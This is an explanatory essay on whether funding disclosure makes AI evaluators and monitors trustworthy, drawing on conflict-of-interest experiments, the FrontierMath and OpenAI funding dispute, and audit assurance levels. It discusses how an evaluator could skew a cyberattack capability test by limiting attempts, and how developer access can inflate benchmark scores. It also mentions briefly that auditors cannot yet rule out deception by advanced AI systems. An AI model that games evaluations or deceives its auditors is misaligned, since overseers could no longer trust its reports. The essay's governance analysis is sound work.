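Disclosure can also change the work itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest could give more biased advice than those who did not disclose theirs, and that listeners did not discount the advice enough. The experiments were guessing games in which advisers helped other people estimate amounts such as the value of the coins in a jar. The conflicted advisers earned more when the other person guessed too high.

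For example, suppose a jar holds $20 and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $23. A listener who trusts the adviser completely is off by $3. If the adviser discloses the conflict and then suggests $27, a listener who takes off $2 as a precaution guesses $25 and is off by $5.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations, which they examined further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate because they have warned the listener, or they may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Sunita Sah and two of those researchers later found that listeners can also feel pressure to follow advice they distrust, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. That pressure is probably weaker for someone reading a published report than for a patient facing a doctor.

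In other experiments, Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build reputations, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Many of Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and gave figures outside it, so the feedback showed they had lied. In the 2005 experiments the range was wide, and an adviser could plausibly claim an honest mistake.

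Cain was defending research Cain had co-written, but the objection is good and useful to anyone designing a monitor. Disclosure seems to work better when somebody can find out whether the advice was wrong. Reputation alone may not be enough. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse.

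An AI evaluator can usually attribute a wrong result to honest error more easily than Koch and Schmidt's advisers could. If it gives a model too few attempts and reports that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack, it can defend the result by saying that it had to stop somewhere. A second team that ran the same tasks with more attempts would give readers the feedback that made disclosure useful in the laboratory.

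The 2005 experiments did not test the supporters' other argument, that disclosure can discourage monitors from accepting money that creates a conflict of interest. The researchers imposed the conflict, so advisers could not turn the money down to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing it. A monitor's managers do have that choice, and they may ask a developer to delay a gift if they know the yearly accounts will show that it arrived while they were testing the developer's model. This effect could easily matter more than any change in how readers treat the report, but it works only if the managers know the disclosure rules before they accept the money.

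### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about undisclosed funding in AI testing involves Epoch AI, a private research organization, so it applies to government monitors only by analogy. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of original and extremely difficult mathematics problems, of which leading models solved fewer than 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25% (Fortune, 2025).

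OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return.

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The article cites a post on the forum LessWrong that said they still did not know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But in its fuller account, Epoch says the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was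 sponsoring the work. Many of them did not know this, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them more systematically.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see every problem and its solution, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Besiroglu had described this protected set as if it already existed, but the fuller account said that Epoch was still finalizing it. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see those 50 problems. Even without the solutions, a company that can see the problems can have its own mathematicians solve them, or train a model on similar ones.

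Because OpenAI had access to the problems, outsiders had to rely on its word about how it had used them, and rival developers took the test without the same advantage. This does not prove that o3's score was inflated. The December acknowledgment named the funder but omitted the access, which mattered more for interpreting the score.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its current page for the hardest problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, says that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

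A government monitor could have a similar problem without taking any money. If it shared its cyberattack tasks with a developer to help fix a weakness, the next model's score on those tasks would be less informative, but the monitor's financial accounts would show nothing unusual.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

Disclosing FrontierMath's funding did not make the benchmark accurate. About 18 months after the public learned who had paid for it, errors remained in 42% of the problems. Epoch released a new version in June 2026 to address them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which left 338. A taxpayer-funded benchmark could have contained the same errors, and readers who judged it by its funding would have trusted it more.

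*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by an outside critic, reported a meaningless formula in the first example problem that Epoch published. Apparently nobody had reported the error before, and the problem's author confirmed it. Outsiders can check only the 12 current problems that Epoch has published. Epoch sensibly keeps the rest private because developers could train their models on them. It could let another research group check the hidden problems in confidence, but it would need OpenAI's written permission for those OpenAI commissioned, a requirement that limits outside checking more than OpenAI's payment does.

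Readers can also trust a monitor too little. If a levy-funded monitor allows a model far more tokens per attempt than a tax-funded one does, its report will probably be more accurate, but a reader who looks only at who paid might believe the less accurate report. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made a similar point about Kesselheim's results. He argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design, data and fairness of reporting, not by its funder.

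Drazen's advice works only if readers can see how the researchers did the work, and even a full description can omit a test that was dropped. Some suspicion of the funder is therefore reasonable, but how much depends on the method. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-funded studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that helped the sponsor. In observational studies, where researchers have more freedom to choose what they compare, the odds were more than 22 times as high. In randomized trials the difference was much smaller. Readers therefore have the most reason to worry when an AI evaluator can choose the tasks, the instructions and the stopping point after seeing early results.

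### What a disclosure needs beside it

A few disclosures are useful by themselves. A legislator who learns that a monitor spent only half its budget can ask why, without knowing anything about its tests. But disclosures meant to help people judge a finding usually aren't enough on their own.

| Disclosure | What readers learn from it alone | What would let them judge the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid, and how much | Whose interests might have influenced the work | The tasks, number of attempts and scoring rules, fixed before the test |
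| A developer's right to review a report | That the published version may be incomplete | A list of the changes requested and the reasons for accepting them |
| A developer's access to the test | That the score may reflect preparation | Results on tasks the developer has not seen |
| No conflicts to declare | Very little about whether the test is sound | A repeat of the test by a separate team |

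Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce justified trust in the most advanced AI systems, because many details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want audit reports to specify which of four levels of assurance they offer. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception, which nobody yet knows how to do. They also want reports to list the assumptions behind each finding and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. From such a report, a reader could learn more than from a funding statement about whether an earlier test still applies to an updated model.

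As Adan and colleagues argue, an evaluator also needs the means to repeat its work. A monitor that publishes its methods but has lost access to the model cannot answer a developer who disputes the result. It should try to secure the right to retest before it publishes.

Some tests require very little trust in whoever runs them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark Epoch introduced in September 2026, made up of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August. Because the problems were unsolved, there was no answer key for a sponsor to see. They are written for Lean, a program that can check a proof regardless of who paid for the test. A sponsor could still influence which problems Epoch chose or how much computing each model received, but both choices are easy to publish.

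Monitors cannot test for biological weapons risks this way, because no program can check whether a model's advice would help an amateur, and publishing the questions could be dangerous. The nearest substitute is to have a second team with security clearances, paid from a different budget, repeat the test and also try its own methods. The monitor could then publish who paid each team and whether their conclusions agreed, while keeping the questions secret.
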